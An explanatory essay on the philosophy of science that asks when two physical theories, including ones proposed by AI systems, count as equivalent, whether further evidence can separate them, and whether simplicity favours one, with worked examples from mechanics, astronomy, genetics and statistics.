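The translation fails when different velocities give the same momentum, because p then doesn't determine v. For example, the Lagrangian L = ½(v₁ − v₂)² for two bodies depends only on the difference between their velocities. The momenta are v₁ − v₂ and v₂ − v₁. Velocities of 5 and 3 give momenta of 2 and −2, but so do 105 and 103. Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, explains that the same thing happens in gauge theories, a large class that includes electromagnetism. Some variables in these theories can change without changing anything physical,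 and the equations don't determine how those variables evolve. Bradley proves that the two forms become equivalent again if physicists remove these variables from both. For the two bodies, that would mean keeping only the distance between them and how fast it changes.

Even where the translation works, it connects a particular L with a particular H, and one motion can have several of each. Let the weight move in two directions, x and y, with the same stiffness in both. The usual Hamiltonian is its energy. *Ambiguity appearing on the Hamiltonian formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016) gives another that produces the same motion:

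H = pₓp_y/m + kxy

Hamilton's rules now make x change at the rate p_y/m and p_y change at the rate −kx, so ma = −kx along x as before, and likewise along y. But this function is not the energy, because it is zero whenever the weight moves only along the x-axis, however fast it goes. A network that had learned this function could predict the motion perfectly, but a physicist who searched the network for the energy might wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about mechanics. The choice of function can also matter outside classical mechanics, since *Not so Classical Mechanics* notes that distinct Hamiltonians can lead to different quantum theories.

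### Standards of equivalence

The loosest standard counts two theories as one if they make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, traces this view to philosophers of the early and mid-20th century, some of whom thought that untestable claims were meaningless. By this standard, an AI theory that was empirically equivalent to ours would be the same theory.

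Few philosophers now accept that two theories are the same if they make the same predictions, and quantum mechanics shows why. Particles always have exact positions in the version developed by the physicist David Bohm, but not in the standard version. The two versions arguably make the same predictions, but they differ on what exists, what the laws are and whether the future is already fixed.

In the 1970s Quine and the philosopher Clark Glymour each proposed that theories are equivalent only if people can translate every claim of one into the other and back again. Glymour's version, definitional equivalence, works like a pair of dictionaries. Someone adds to each theory a definition of every term that only the other theory uses. The two enlarged theories must then have exactly the same consequences. (Quine's version had technical faults, and according to Weatherall, repairing them turns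 it into Glymour's.)

A theory of families that uses the word "parent" is equivalent in this sense to one that uses "child", because x is a child of y exactly when y is a parent of x. A theory that uses "mother" and "father" is not equivalent to one that uses only "parent". A parent can be defined as a mother or a father, but "mother" can't be defined using "parent" alone, so translating the first theory into the second loses information.

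Newton's theory of gravity has the same problem. In its standard form, spacetime is flat and masses produce a gravitational potential, a quantity with a value at every point, whose slope makes bodies accelerate. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs wrote a version without a gravitational force, in which mass curves spacetime, as in Einstein's theory, and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. Bodies move in the same way in both versions for the same arrangement of mass.

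Glymour compared the theories' models, where a model is a full mathematical description of one situation that the theory allows. Each model of the standard theory corresponds to exactly one model of the curved theory, but each model of the curved theory corresponds to many standard ones. For example, two stones might float side by side, far from all other matter. In one standard model, there is no gravitational field and the stones do not accelerate. In another, a uniform field fills all space and both stones accelerate together, along with any instrument that might have detected the field. In the curved theory, these are a single situation, so Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

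Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, objects that this reasoning would also split electromagnetism into two theories. Physicists describe electromagnetism with either fields or potentials. Many potentials give the same field, much as measuring heights from a different zero leaves every slope unchanged. Physicists switch freely between the two descriptions because they treat potentials that give the same field as representing the same physical situation.

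Weatherall therefore proposes a looser standard, building on work by the philosopher Hans Halvorson. It represents each theory as a category, a collection of models with links showing which models share the same structure. Two theories are equivalent if some translation preserves the models' observable content and all the links between them. Translating a model into the other theory and back may produce a different model, as long as both represent the same situation in the original theory.

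Whether the standard and curved theories of gravity are equivalent then depends on how people understand the standard theory. They are equivalent if its two models of the floating stones describe one situation in two ways, but not if the models describe different situations.

| Standard | Standard and curved Newtonian gravity |
|---|---|
| Same predictions | One theory |
| Definitional equivalence | Two theories |
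| Equivalent categories, if the two models of the stones are different situations | Two theories |
| Equivalent categories, if the two models of the stones are the same situation | One theory |

Weatherall leans towards treating the models as descriptions of the same situation, because no observation could distinguish them and treating them as different leads to contradictions when matter fills the whole universe evenly. If that is right, a theory with flat spacetime and a theory with curved spacetime can make the same claims about the world. Anyone who thinks there must be a fact about whether spacetime is curved will reject this conclusion, and Weatherall concedes that their position is probably tenable.

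These standards form a scale, and two theories that meet a stricter one also meet the looser ones. Barrett and Halvorson (2015) argue in *Morita Equivalence* that definitional equivalence is too strict and equivalence of categories too loose. Geometers can build Euclid's geometry from points or from lines, but the two versions fail Glymour's test because his dictionaries can't introduce a new type of object. Barrett and Halvorson's intermediate standard allows this. Equivalence of categories can be too loose because a category may leave out what is inside the models. If every model in a physical theory's category were replaced with a featureless dot and the links were kept, the result would pass the test for equivalent categories, at least formally, without describing anything physical.

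### Two disputed cases

Textbooks treat Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as one theory, usually without explaining why. In 2009 the philosopher Jill North argued that they are two theories. Lagrangian mechanics describes each body by its position and velocity, while Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum, and the mathematical spaces built from these quantities have different structures. North thought that the Hamiltonian space had less structure and that physicists should prefer it for that reason.

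In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) agrees that the structures differ but prefers the Lagrangian one. Velocity is by definition the rate at which position changes, so Lagrangian mechanics starts from a fact that holds for every classical system. In Hamiltonian mechanics, the connection between momentum and velocity depends on which H is used. For example, with the unusual Hamiltonian for the two-directional spring, the momentum pₓ corresponds to the velocity along y.

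A difference in mathematical structure may not be enough to make two theories. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, gives an example from general relativity, where physicists can write time with a plus sign and space with a minus sign, or the other way round. The two versions have different mathematical structures, but it would be odd to call them rival theories of gravity. Barrett also applies the category standard to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics. For systems in which every velocity has its own momentum, the two forms are equivalent on one natural understanding of what each contains, but not on others. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, thinks their differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories.

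The dispute matters when an AI's theory has a different structure from ours, because the difference shows little until someone explains which parts of the structure are supposed to describe the world. A plus sign in place of a minus sign probably isn't one of those parts. North, Curiel and Barrett disagree about whether momentum, in place of velocity, is one.

Quantum mechanics is a famous example of two theories that turned out to be one. In the mid-1920s, Werner Heisenberg had a theory based on matrices (arrays of numbers) and Erwin Schrödinger had one based on waves. The theories seemed to fit the data equally well, but each man found the other's repellent. In 1926, Schrödinger and the physicist Carl Eckart each published arguments that the theories were equivalent, and physicists soon treated them as one.

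But the philosopher of physics F. A. Muller showed in 1997 that those arguments fell short. Frost-Arnold and Magnus report that he found the theories of 1926 did not even make all the same predictions. Schrödinger also thought of particles as small lumps of vibrating, electrically charged matter, and nothing in Heisenberg's theory corresponded to the lumps. The mathematician John von Neumann later expressed both theories in a single mathematical framework, which he set out in a 1932 book. By then physicists had revised both theories and given up the lumps.

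So only the later versions are equivalent, not the ones that Heisenberg and Schrödinger first proposed. Treating the original theories as one was a mistake, but it did no harm because it helped physicists develop them. A similar mistake could do harm if someone dismissed an AI's theory as a copy of ours because of a proof that covered only a version with parts left out.

### Norton's argument and surplus structure

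In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), the philosopher John Norton argues that we should expect such copies when a reasonably short proof has shown that two theories make all the same predictions.

To prove that two theories make the same predictions, a person needs a manageable description of everything each theory predicts. No one can list the predictions one by one, so the description has to use the theory's own quantities and laws. If the two theories' quantities and laws had nothing in common, a person would almost certainly not find a short proof, so a short proof is a sign that the theories are closely related. If each converts into the other without loss, they are probably one theory. If one theory has a part left over, the other makes the same predictions without it, so that part is probably surplus structure, which corresponds to nothing in the world.

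A good example is the theory of electricity and magnetism that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed before Einstein's special relativity. Lorentz believed in an ether, a medium that fills space and has a true state of rest. In his theory, clocks moving through the ether slow down and rods shrink by just the amounts needed to hide the motion. To turn this into Einstein's theory, a physicist accepts the readings of the moving clocks and rods as correct and drops the ether's state of rest. Lorentz kept insisting that the state of rest was real. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, notes that no experiment could have shown which of infinitely many steady motions was the true state of rest, and physicists came to regard that state as fictional.

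Norton claims only that such theories are strong candidates for being one theory, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus explain why we can't automatically conclude that they are. Treating two theories as one usually means denying that something in one of them is real, and that denial may be wrong. Frost-Arnold and Magnus suggest asking whether later instruments might detect the disputed item. Before physicists could detect neutrinos, removing them from the theory would have been rash, since better detectors were a reasonable hope. Absolute velocity is different, because no improvement to existing instruments would bring anyone closer to measuring it. Frost-Arnold and Magnus also suggest asking whether the item helps scientists develop the theory further, and keeping it if it does.

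Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is a difficult case on both counts. A critic can call the particles' exact positions surplus, because the standard theory makes the same predictions without them. Bohm's supporters reply that the positions are essential because they explain what happens between measurements. Frost-Arnold and Magnus add that Bohm's theory needs absolute velocities, so accepting it would require physicists to bring back something they had discarded as surplus.

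Norton's argument applies only when someone has proved that two theories agree on every possible observation, so it covers fewer AI theories than it might seem to. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits matched Newton's theory in many tests, but nobody derived that match from the network's structure, so the match is no evidence that the network contains Newton's theory in another form. The argument also depends on the proof being short. AI systems can now produce long and difficult proofs, and a match that took thousands of pages to establish would be much weaker evidence that the two theories are alike.

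### Same form, different meaning

In 1982, the philosopher Lawrence Sklar raised an objection that applies to all the standards based on translation. Two theories can match perfectly in form without being about the same thing. Weatherall illustrates this with the mathematics of random motion, which describes both a grain of pollen in water and the price of a share. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns one theory into the other, but they are still different theories because one is about pollen and the other is about shares.

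Requiring that a translation preserve observations rules out the pollen example, because measuring a grain's position is not the same as reading a share price. But the requirement doesn't help when the theories disagree about things nobody can observe. The philosopher Kevin Coffey argues that equivalence is always a question of interpretation. It depends on whether two theories describe the same things, arranged in the same way and governed by the same laws. On this view, comparing the mathematics can't settle whether the two versions of Newtonian gravity are one theory. The philosopher Trevor Teitel goes further and doubts that formal standards tell us much about anything outside mathematics.

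Philosophers of physics disagree about this question in string theory, which attempts to unite gravity with the rest of physics. In what physicists call T-duality, a theory in which one dimension of space curls up into a circle of radius R matches another in which the radius is 1/R. In suitable units, a circle of radius 2 is paired with a circle of radius ½. Dean Rickles holds that the theories describe the same underlying structure and that the difference in radius is an illusion. Jeremy Butterfield replies that 2 and ½ are different radii, so the theories contradict each other even though they correspond perfectly.

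Weatherall accepts that equivalent theories must have the same interpretation but doubts that this makes the formal standards useless. People can also express an interpretation in more than one way, so they still need a way to tell when two interpretations are the same. Trying to translate the mathematics also helps people see which questions of interpretation they have to answer. For example, they have to decide whether the floating stones are in one situation or two only when they try to match the two theories of gravity.

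Weatherall's position is the more useful one for a trained network, which comes without an interpretation. People have to supply one, and attempting a translation at least shows them the options.

### A procedure for an AI's theory

A scientist who receives an AI's theory can therefore start by trying to translate it:

1. Write down both theories' quantities and laws, and how each quantity connects with measurements. If nobody can extract laws from the AI's theory, the procedure stops here.
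2. Define each quantity of the AI's theory in terms of ours, and each of ours in terms of the AI's, without changing what either theory predicts for any measurement.
3. Check that each theory's laws follow from the other's under these definitions. Agreement on a sample of numbers is not enough.
4. Translate in one direction and then back, and see whether anything has changed.
5. List whatever has no translation, and note whether either theory needs it to make its predictions.

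Suppose that an AI system proposes a theory of the weight on a spring that has no force, mass or energy in it. It has a size A, which never changes, and an angle θ, which grows at a constant rate ω. The position and velocity of the weight are

x = A cos θ and v = −ωA sin θ

The AI's theory looks nothing like ma = −kx, but we can translate between them by setting ω² = k/m and A² = x² + v²/ω². For example, with a mass of 1, a stiffness of 4, a displacement of 3 and a velocity of 8, ω is 2 and A is 5. Each theory's laws also follow from the other's. Our law gives an acceleration of −ω²x, and calculus shows that A therefore stays constant and θ grows at the rate ω. Conversely, the AI's two laws give an acceleration of −ω²x, which is −kx/m.

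When the weight hangs motionless, A is zero and θ can have any value, so the AI's theory has many descriptions of this state, while ours has one. The angle doesn't affect any prediction there, so it is reasonable to call it surplus.

The other item is in our theory, which has separate values for k and m, while the AI's theory contains only their ratio. The AI's theory therefore can't distinguish a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 4 from a mass of 2 on a spring of stiffness 8. Both swing the same way when left alone, so for free swinging the separate values look like surplus too. But if someone pushes each resting weight with a force of 1, our theory predicts that the lighter one will start with an acceleration of 1 and the heavier one with an acceleration of ½. The AI's theory makes no prediction about pushes until somebody adds a law for them.

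## Can further evidence separate them?

The two theories of the spring make the same predictions while the weight swings freely, but different ones once somebody pushes it. A new kind of test can separate theories that match on all the available tests, so it makes sense to look for one before judging the theories on other grounds.

### Why a match may not last

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that nobody can be sure a match is permanent. They started from three claims that few philosophers dispute:

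1. What counts as observable depends on the knowledge and instruments of the time. Scientists often propose something as a purely theoretical entity and later find a way to detect it.
2. Theories usually need auxiliary assumptions before they yield any predictions.
3. Auxiliary assumptions change. Scientists drop some that they used to rely on, and find new ones that let them derive further predictions.

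New instruments and auxiliary assumptions add to a theory's observable consequences, and dropping an assumption removes some. Two theories can therefore have the same observable consequences given today's science but different ones later. Laudan and Leplin accept that some theories may match forever, but they deny that anyone can prove this in advance by logic alone.

Laudan and Leplin consider a version of van Fraassen's rival theories, in which the centre of mass of the universe is either at rest or moving at an absolute velocity v. Suppose physicists came to expect a new particle, the "bason", which absolute motion produces. Counting basons would then measure v. Someone who believed in rest could reply that basons also appear spontaneously, but would have to assume their frequency, which the theory with motion explains. Laudan and Leplin concede that extra assumptions of this kind can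 always make the theories' predictions match again. But our only reason for believing that absolute velocity has no effects is that Newton's mechanics implies it, and Newton's mechanics could turn out to be wrong.

*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two common replies to the view that further evidence can separate matching theories. One is to compare whole systems of belief, including all auxiliary assumptions, instead of single theories. The other is that even if evidence eventually separates each matching pair, a new rival may have appeared by then, so scientists may always face some theory that matches theirs.

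Neither reply matters much to someone comparing one AI theory with one accepted theory, who only needs to know whether the predictions of these two could ever differ. Acuña and Dieks (2013) take a similar view in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*. They think Laudan and Leplin have shown that science has tools that may solve the problem of underdetermination in a given case, but have not refuted the problem itself.

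### Ptolemy, Tycho and Copernicus

Evidence can take a long time to separate rival theories, as the three systems of astronomy that Kuhn and Carrier discuss show. Ptolemy's system dates from the 2nd century, Copernicus's from 1543 and Tycho's from 1588. Astronomers could adjust all three to fit the observed positions of the planets about equally well.

Telescope observations of Venus contradicted Ptolemy's system and fit Copernicus's. In Ptolemy's system, Venus moves on a small circle whose centre always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun, and that whole circle is nearer to us than the Sun is. The Sun therefore lights mostly the far side of Venus, and we should never see more than a crescent. In Copernicus's system, Venus goes round the Sun, so we should see nearly all of its lit face when it is on the far side of the Sun. Venus is only a point of light to the naked eye, but in late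 1610 Galileo watched it through a telescope as it changed from nearly full to a crescent.

Galileo's argument depended on the auxiliary assumption that Venus shines by reflected sunlight. A supporter of Ptolemy could also have moved Venus's small circle to the far side of the Sun, since nobody had measured Venus's distance. But Venus would then always have looked more than half full. It can't show both a crescent and a nearly full face if its small circle lies entirely on one side of the Sun.

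Tycho's system survived because Venus circles the Sun in it, as in Copernicus's. The two systems can agree on every distance and direction among the Sun, the Earth and the planets at every moment, so only observations of the stars could show whether the Earth moves.

If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly over the year against more distant ones. Half of this shift is called the star's parallax. Tycho could measure angles to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) and saw no shift. For Copernicus to be right, the stars had to be more than 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. Tycho found that distance unbelievable, but Copernicans accepted it.

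In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley looked for parallax with a much better instrument. He found that a star moved by about 20 arcseconds to either side of its average position each year, but at the wrong times of year for parallax. In 1729 he published an explanation of this effect, which astronomers call aberration. A person running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, and a telescope on a moving Earth has to tilt forward to catch the light. The angle in radians is approximately the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. With modern figures of 30 and 300,000 kilometres per second, that is 1/10,000 of a radian, or about 20.6 arcseconds.

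Astronomers did not detect parallax itself until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured about 0.3 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni. This is 200 times smaller than the smallest shift Tycho could have seen, and it puts the star nearly 700,000 times as far away as the Sun.

| Observation | Ptolemy | Tycho | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus changes from nearly full to a crescent (1610) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
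| Stars shift by about 20 arcseconds (1729) | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| A nearby star shifts by about 0.3 arcseconds (1838) | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The systems of Tycho and Copernicus had matched for about 140 years. Even then, a supporter of Tycho could have kept the Earth still by giving each star a yearly loop of its own. Aberration is equally large for near and distant stars, so the radius of each loop would have to be proportional to the star's distance from the Earth. For 61 Cygni, the radius would be nearly 70 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. No observation of the stars' positions rules this out, but there is no reason for the stars to move that way.

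### Evidence from outside the match

Most astronomers had given up Tycho's system well before 1729, largely because of Newton's *Principia* of 1687. This fits a second claim by Laudan and Leplin, that a theory can gain support from evidence it does not predict.

Their example is continental drift, the theory that every region of the Earth used to have a different latitude and longitude. It implies that every region's climate has changed, and that the magnetism in a region's old iron-bearing rocks lines up differently with the magnetic pole than the magnetism in its recent ones. In the 1950s and 1960s, studies of rock magnetism strongly supported the magnetic claim, and with it the theory of drift. The studies therefore also supported the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

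Indirect evidence can favour one of two theories that make identical predictions if only that one follows from a wider theory with evidence of its own. Newton's mechanics had support from falling bodies and the tides, and it implies that a light Earth must go round a heavy Sun. The tides therefore counted as evidence for Copernicus's arrangement of the planets and against Tycho's, even though Copernicus's arrangement does not itself imply tides.

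Laudan and Leplin add that a correct prediction may provide no support for a theory. They imagine a preacher who holds that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. The evidence is a study of 1,000 boys who had to read scripture from the age of seven and had all reached puberty by sixteen. The prediction was correct, but it doesn't support the preacher's theory because the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

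Their principle that support passes from a theory to its consequences does not always hold. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and reveals that it is red. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. "It is the ace of hearts" implies "it is an ace", but the probability of an ace is unchanged, because 4 in 52 equals 2 in 26. A consequence is always at least as probable as the theory that implies it, so evidence that makes a wide theory very probable must make its consequences very probable too. The argument works for Newton's mechanics in 1729 and for continental drift after the magnetic studies, but a wide theory with only slight support may pass none of it on to its consequences.

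### Rivals built by rule

Laudan and Leplin knew of no rule that would produce a genuine rival for every theory. André Kukla defended such rules in *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?* (1996). Given any theory T, according to *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kukla can immediately write down several others:

- All of T's observable consequences are true, but T is false.
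- The world behaves as T describes whenever someone is observing it, and in some other specified way when nobody is.
- Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.

The argument about changing instruments does not apply to these rivals. The first, for example, includes whatever T's observable consequences turn out to be, so if a new telescope makes more of T's consequences observable, the rival includes those too.

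A simpler rule removes everything unobservable from a theory T and keeps its predictions. Laudan and Leplin objected that the result is not a rival to T, because anyone who accepts T already accepts its predictions. Kukla's version avoids this objection by adding that T is false, so nobody can accept it together with T, but it still relies on T for every prediction.

According to Dudău's *Algorithmic rivals*, Kukla argues that scientists should give a reason for ignoring these constructions, because they fit the evidence and are either true or false. Dudău replies that they do not qualify as genuine theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford instead argues that deceiving beings threaten every belief equally, including the belief that there is a table in the room, so they pose no special problem for science. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan complains more generally that arguments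 of this kind treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable to believe.

This suggests testing whether anyone can work out the predictions of an AI's theory without first working out the accepted theory's, though it doesn't show that Kukla's rivals are false. The theory that describes the spring by a size and an angle passes, since positions and velocities can be calculated from it alone. The planetary network that Vafa and colleagues trained also passes. Its training data came from a simulation based on the accepted laws, but the trained network can be run without them. The rescued version of Tycho's system fails, because finding out how each star must loop requires calculating what an observer on a moving Earth would see.

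### Choosing the experiment

If a rival passes that check, experimenters can look for the measurement on which its predictions differ most from the accepted theory's, relative to the measurement error.

The accepted law y = 2x and the rival that adds 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) differ by only 0.056 at x = 1.5, but by 2.4 at x = 4. If a single measurement of y has a typical error of 0.5, the error is much larger than the first difference and much smaller than the second. Averaging n measurements divides the error by only √n, so it would take about 1,800 measurements at x = 1.5 to separate the laws as well as one measurement at x = 4.

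AI systems now choose experiments as well as propose theories, and this rule can mislead them. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to find an unknown equation with three inputs. The output fell smoothly as one of the inputs increased, except for a narrow peak that covered 7 per cent of that input's range and rose to 31 times the measurement noise. Each agent started with data from four random points outside the peak. It then had 12 rounds in which to propose equations and choose two new points to measure.

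| Over 32 trials | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at least once inside the peak region | 19 | 1 |
| Found the equation | 7 | 0 |

Choosing points at random would have reached the peak region in about 82 per cent of trials, so both agents did worse than chance. This was because their leading equations were all smooth curves, which agreed across the gap where the peak was and disagreed mainly at one end of the range. GPT-6.1-Sol typically chose points with 92 per cent of the largest disagreement available, compared with 48 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1-Sol's top three equations usually differed by less than the noise, so it used most of its measurements trying to separate nearly identical, incorrect curves.

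A comparison of two models can't prove that following disagreement caused the failure. GPT-6.1-Sol also proposed fewer equations, about 23 per trial against about 39 for Sonnet 5.5, and both agents tended to choose whole numbers. Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that did not. Still, neither agent found the equation without measuring inside the peak region. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all ten where it measured at three or more positions in that region, and in one of the 22 where it measured at one or two.

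Cang recommends spreading the early measurements across the widest gaps in the data and then concentrating on anything unexpected. A simple program that always measured in the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials, although it did not have to work out which input to vary.

Experimenters comparing an AI's theory with the accepted one should therefore also test where the two agree. Tests where they disagree can show which theory is worse, but are a poor way to discover that both are wrong about the same cases and that a theory nobody has thought of is better than either.

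### Watching and intervening

Many datasets come from observing a system without changing it, and McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that such data rarely reveal the mechanism. Scientists usually observe only signs of the process that interests them, such as symptoms or visible traits, and several mechanisms can produce the same signs with the same frequencies. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimates of those frequencies more precise, but it can't separate mechanisms that produce the same frequencies.

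McCormick also proves a limit on any method, human or machine, that always names a single answer. Suppose two mechanisms produce the same data but imply different answers to some question, such as what a treatment would do. The method receives the same data in both cases, so if it is right 70 per cent of the time under one mechanism, it can be right at most 30 per cent of the time under the other. Any such method must be wrong at least half the time under at least one of the two mechanisms.

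Gregor Mendel's pea plants provide an example. In Mendel's theory, a plant carries two factors for seed shape and two for seed colour, and passes on one of each at random. A seed is round if it has at least one factor for round, and yellow if it has at least one for yellow. When two hybrids with one factor of each kind are crossed, three quarters of the offspring are round and three quarters are yellow. McCormick's rival theory has no hereditary factors. Two weighted coin flips determine each seed's shape and colour, with a ¾ chance of round and a ¾ chance of yellow.

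The theories match perfectly on crosses between hybrids. They come apart in a testcross, where the experimenter crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant. That plant can pass on only the factors for wrinkled and green, so on Mendel's theory half the offspring are round and half are yellow. The coin flips stay the same. For 1,200 offspring, the expected numbers are:

| | Round yellow | Round green | Wrinkled yellow | Wrinkled green |
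|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids crossed, both theories | 675 | 225 | 225 | 75 |
| Testcross, Mendel | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Testcross, coin flips | 675 | 225 | 225 | 75 |

Another million offspring from crosses between hybrids would not help to choose between the theories, but a few dozen from a testcross would.

McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated crosses and used them to predict the offspring of a testcross between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. One group of 60 networks trained only on unlabeled data from crosses between hybrids. Another group trained on data from four kinds of cross, each with a label. Among the best networks, the average distance from their group's mean prediction was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. The second group agreed more because it had trained on the testcross itself, so the result is weaker evidence than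 it looks.

An intervention helps because it separates things that usually occur together. In the 19th century, many doctors blamed cholera on foul air. Foul air and contaminated water were found in the same districts, so the theory predicted outbreaks quite well, and cleaning up those districts often improved people's health. The evidence that eventually favoured germs came from comparing people with different water supplies, and from laboratory work in which scientists isolated microbes and used them to cause infections. The water comparisons worked like experiments, although no one had intervened to test the theory, because the water supply varied separately from the air.

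McCormick wants anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to name at least one test that would rule it out. It is reasonable to ask the same of an AI system that proposes a theory, because this gives experimenters a test to run. The inductive bias probe that Vafa and colleagues used is also an intervention, but on their network rather than on the planets. It can reveal what a network has learned, but not whether what it learned is true.

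### Matches that no experiment can break

Physicists have reason to be slow to conclude that evidence can never separate two matching theories. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes rival theories of gravity that the classic tests of Einstein's theory cannot separate but modern tests conceivably could.

Some theories would still match whatever experiment we ran. If Newton's mechanics is true, nobody can measure an absolute velocity. Nobody can find out whether time is a circle or an endless line along which history repeats, either. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports another example, from the philosopher John Earman, in general relativity. Einstein's equations allow universes with different overall shapes that would look the same to every observer inside them. Even an observer who lived forever could not tell which universe they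 were in, because they would never receive signals from enough of it.

Further evidence cannot separate Kukla's rivals either. It also cannot separate two formulations that turn out to be the same theory, but in that case there is nothing left to decide.

Other theories make different predictions, but the difference may be too small for anyone to detect. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) discusses examples from real physics, including theories of electromagnetism in which the photon has no mass and theories in which it has a tiny one. Their predictions differ slightly, so nobody can dismiss them as one theory in different notation, but the difference shrinks as the mass gets smaller.

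The rivals to y = 2x behave in the same way if we replace the 0.1 in the added term with a smaller number c. At x = 4 the difference from the accepted law is 24c. An instrument accurate to 0.01 can't detect it if c is below about 0.0004, and one 100 times more accurate can't detect it if c is below about 0.000004. Experiments of this kind can refute the accepted theory, but they can't rule out every rival. A measurement could show that the photon has a mass, but not that its mass is exactly zero, because a small enough mass would fit the same result.

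## Is the simpler theory more likely to be true?

When two theories fit the available tests equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a policy called Occam's razor. But theories can be simple in different ways. One theory may involve fewer kinds of entity than another, contain fewer adjustable numbers (numbers set by fitting the theory to data), or be shorter to write down.

These kinds of simplicity can favour different theories, as they do with McCormick's two theories of pea plants, which both fit crosses between hybrids. The coin-flip theory has fewer entities, because it has no hereditary factors, and it takes fewer words to state. But it has two adjustable numbers, the chance of a round seed and the chance of a yellow one, and both have to be set to ¾. Mendel's theory has no adjustable numbers. Each hybrid parent passes on the factor for round half the time, so a seed has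 a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of getting it from neither parent, and a ¾ chance of being round. Someone who chose the theory with fewer entities or the shorter statement would have chosen the wrong one.

### Fewer adjustable numbers

A formula with many adjustable numbers warrants caution when the aim is to predict, because measurements contain random errors and the formula can fit those errors as well as the real pattern. It then fits the old data very well but predicts new data badly, which statisticians call overfitting.

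In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a correction this requires. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, gives each formula a score, and the lowest score is the best:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers. L is the likelihood, the probability that the formula gives to the observed data once those numbers have their best-fitting values, and ln L is its natural logarithm. Suppose that one formula has two adjustable numbers and another has five:

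| | Two adjustable numbers | Five adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ln L | −50 | −48 |
| 2k | 4 | 10 |
| −2 ln L | 100 | 96 |
| AIC | 104 | 106 |

The formula with five numbers fits better, since it raises ln L by 2, making the data about 7.4 times as probable. But the simpler formula scores slightly better overall, because the three extra numbers add a 6-point penalty, and offsetting that would require making the data more than 20 times as probable.

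The term 2k corrects for the difference between fitting old data and predicting new data. In a large sample, each adjustable number raises ln L by about ½ on average merely by fitting the errors in the original data. New data of the same kind contain different errors, so the same adjustment lowers ln L by about ½ on average. The original ln L therefore overstates how well the formula will do on new data by about 1 for each adjustable number. Subtracting k corrects for this, and Akaike then multiplied the result by −2, which turns −k into 2k.

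The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into the debate about simplicity in 1994. They argued that simplicity matters because it affects predictive accuracy, so we don't have to assume that nature is simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reports that most philosophers now think the lesson is limited. For example, AIC does not explain why anyone should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's.

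Part of the difficulty is counting a theory's adjustable numbers. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that AIC can compare formulas only when they draw on the same set of adjustable numbers, because otherwise the count has no fixed meaning. For instance, 0.25 and 0.73 can be combined into the single number 0.2753 by alternating their digits.

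Forster and Sober themselves also pointed out that someone could wait for the data, find a complicated curve that passes through every point, and present it as a theory with no adjustable numbers. That theory would receive no penalty. Sterkenburg replies that guarantees of this kind hold only for families of curves that people choose before they see the data. This affects many AI theories, because symbolic regression tries many formulas on the data before it returns one. The count of adjustable numbers in the final formula therefore understates how much freedom the search had to fit errors in the data.

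A more basic limit is that AIC gives no reason to prefer one of two theories whose predictions are identical, because it estimates only how accurately a theory will predict. Take van Fraassen's rivals to Newton's theory, in which the solar system moves at an absolute velocity v. AIC's 2-point penalty for an adjustable number shouldn't apply to v. Changing v affects no prediction, so it can't fit the theory to errors in the data, and there is no overfitting to correct.

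### Simplicity in machine learning

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity with a more general argument from the mathematics of machine learning. For example, a system might learn to recognise sea bass in pictures from an underwater camera. It has a class of possible rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on some labelled examples. We then want to know whether that rule will do about as well on new pictures.

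The answer depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of this is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "every fish longer than t is a sea bass" can label a single fish either way, depending on t. But if two fish differ in length, no value of t makes the shorter one a sea bass and the longer one something else, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

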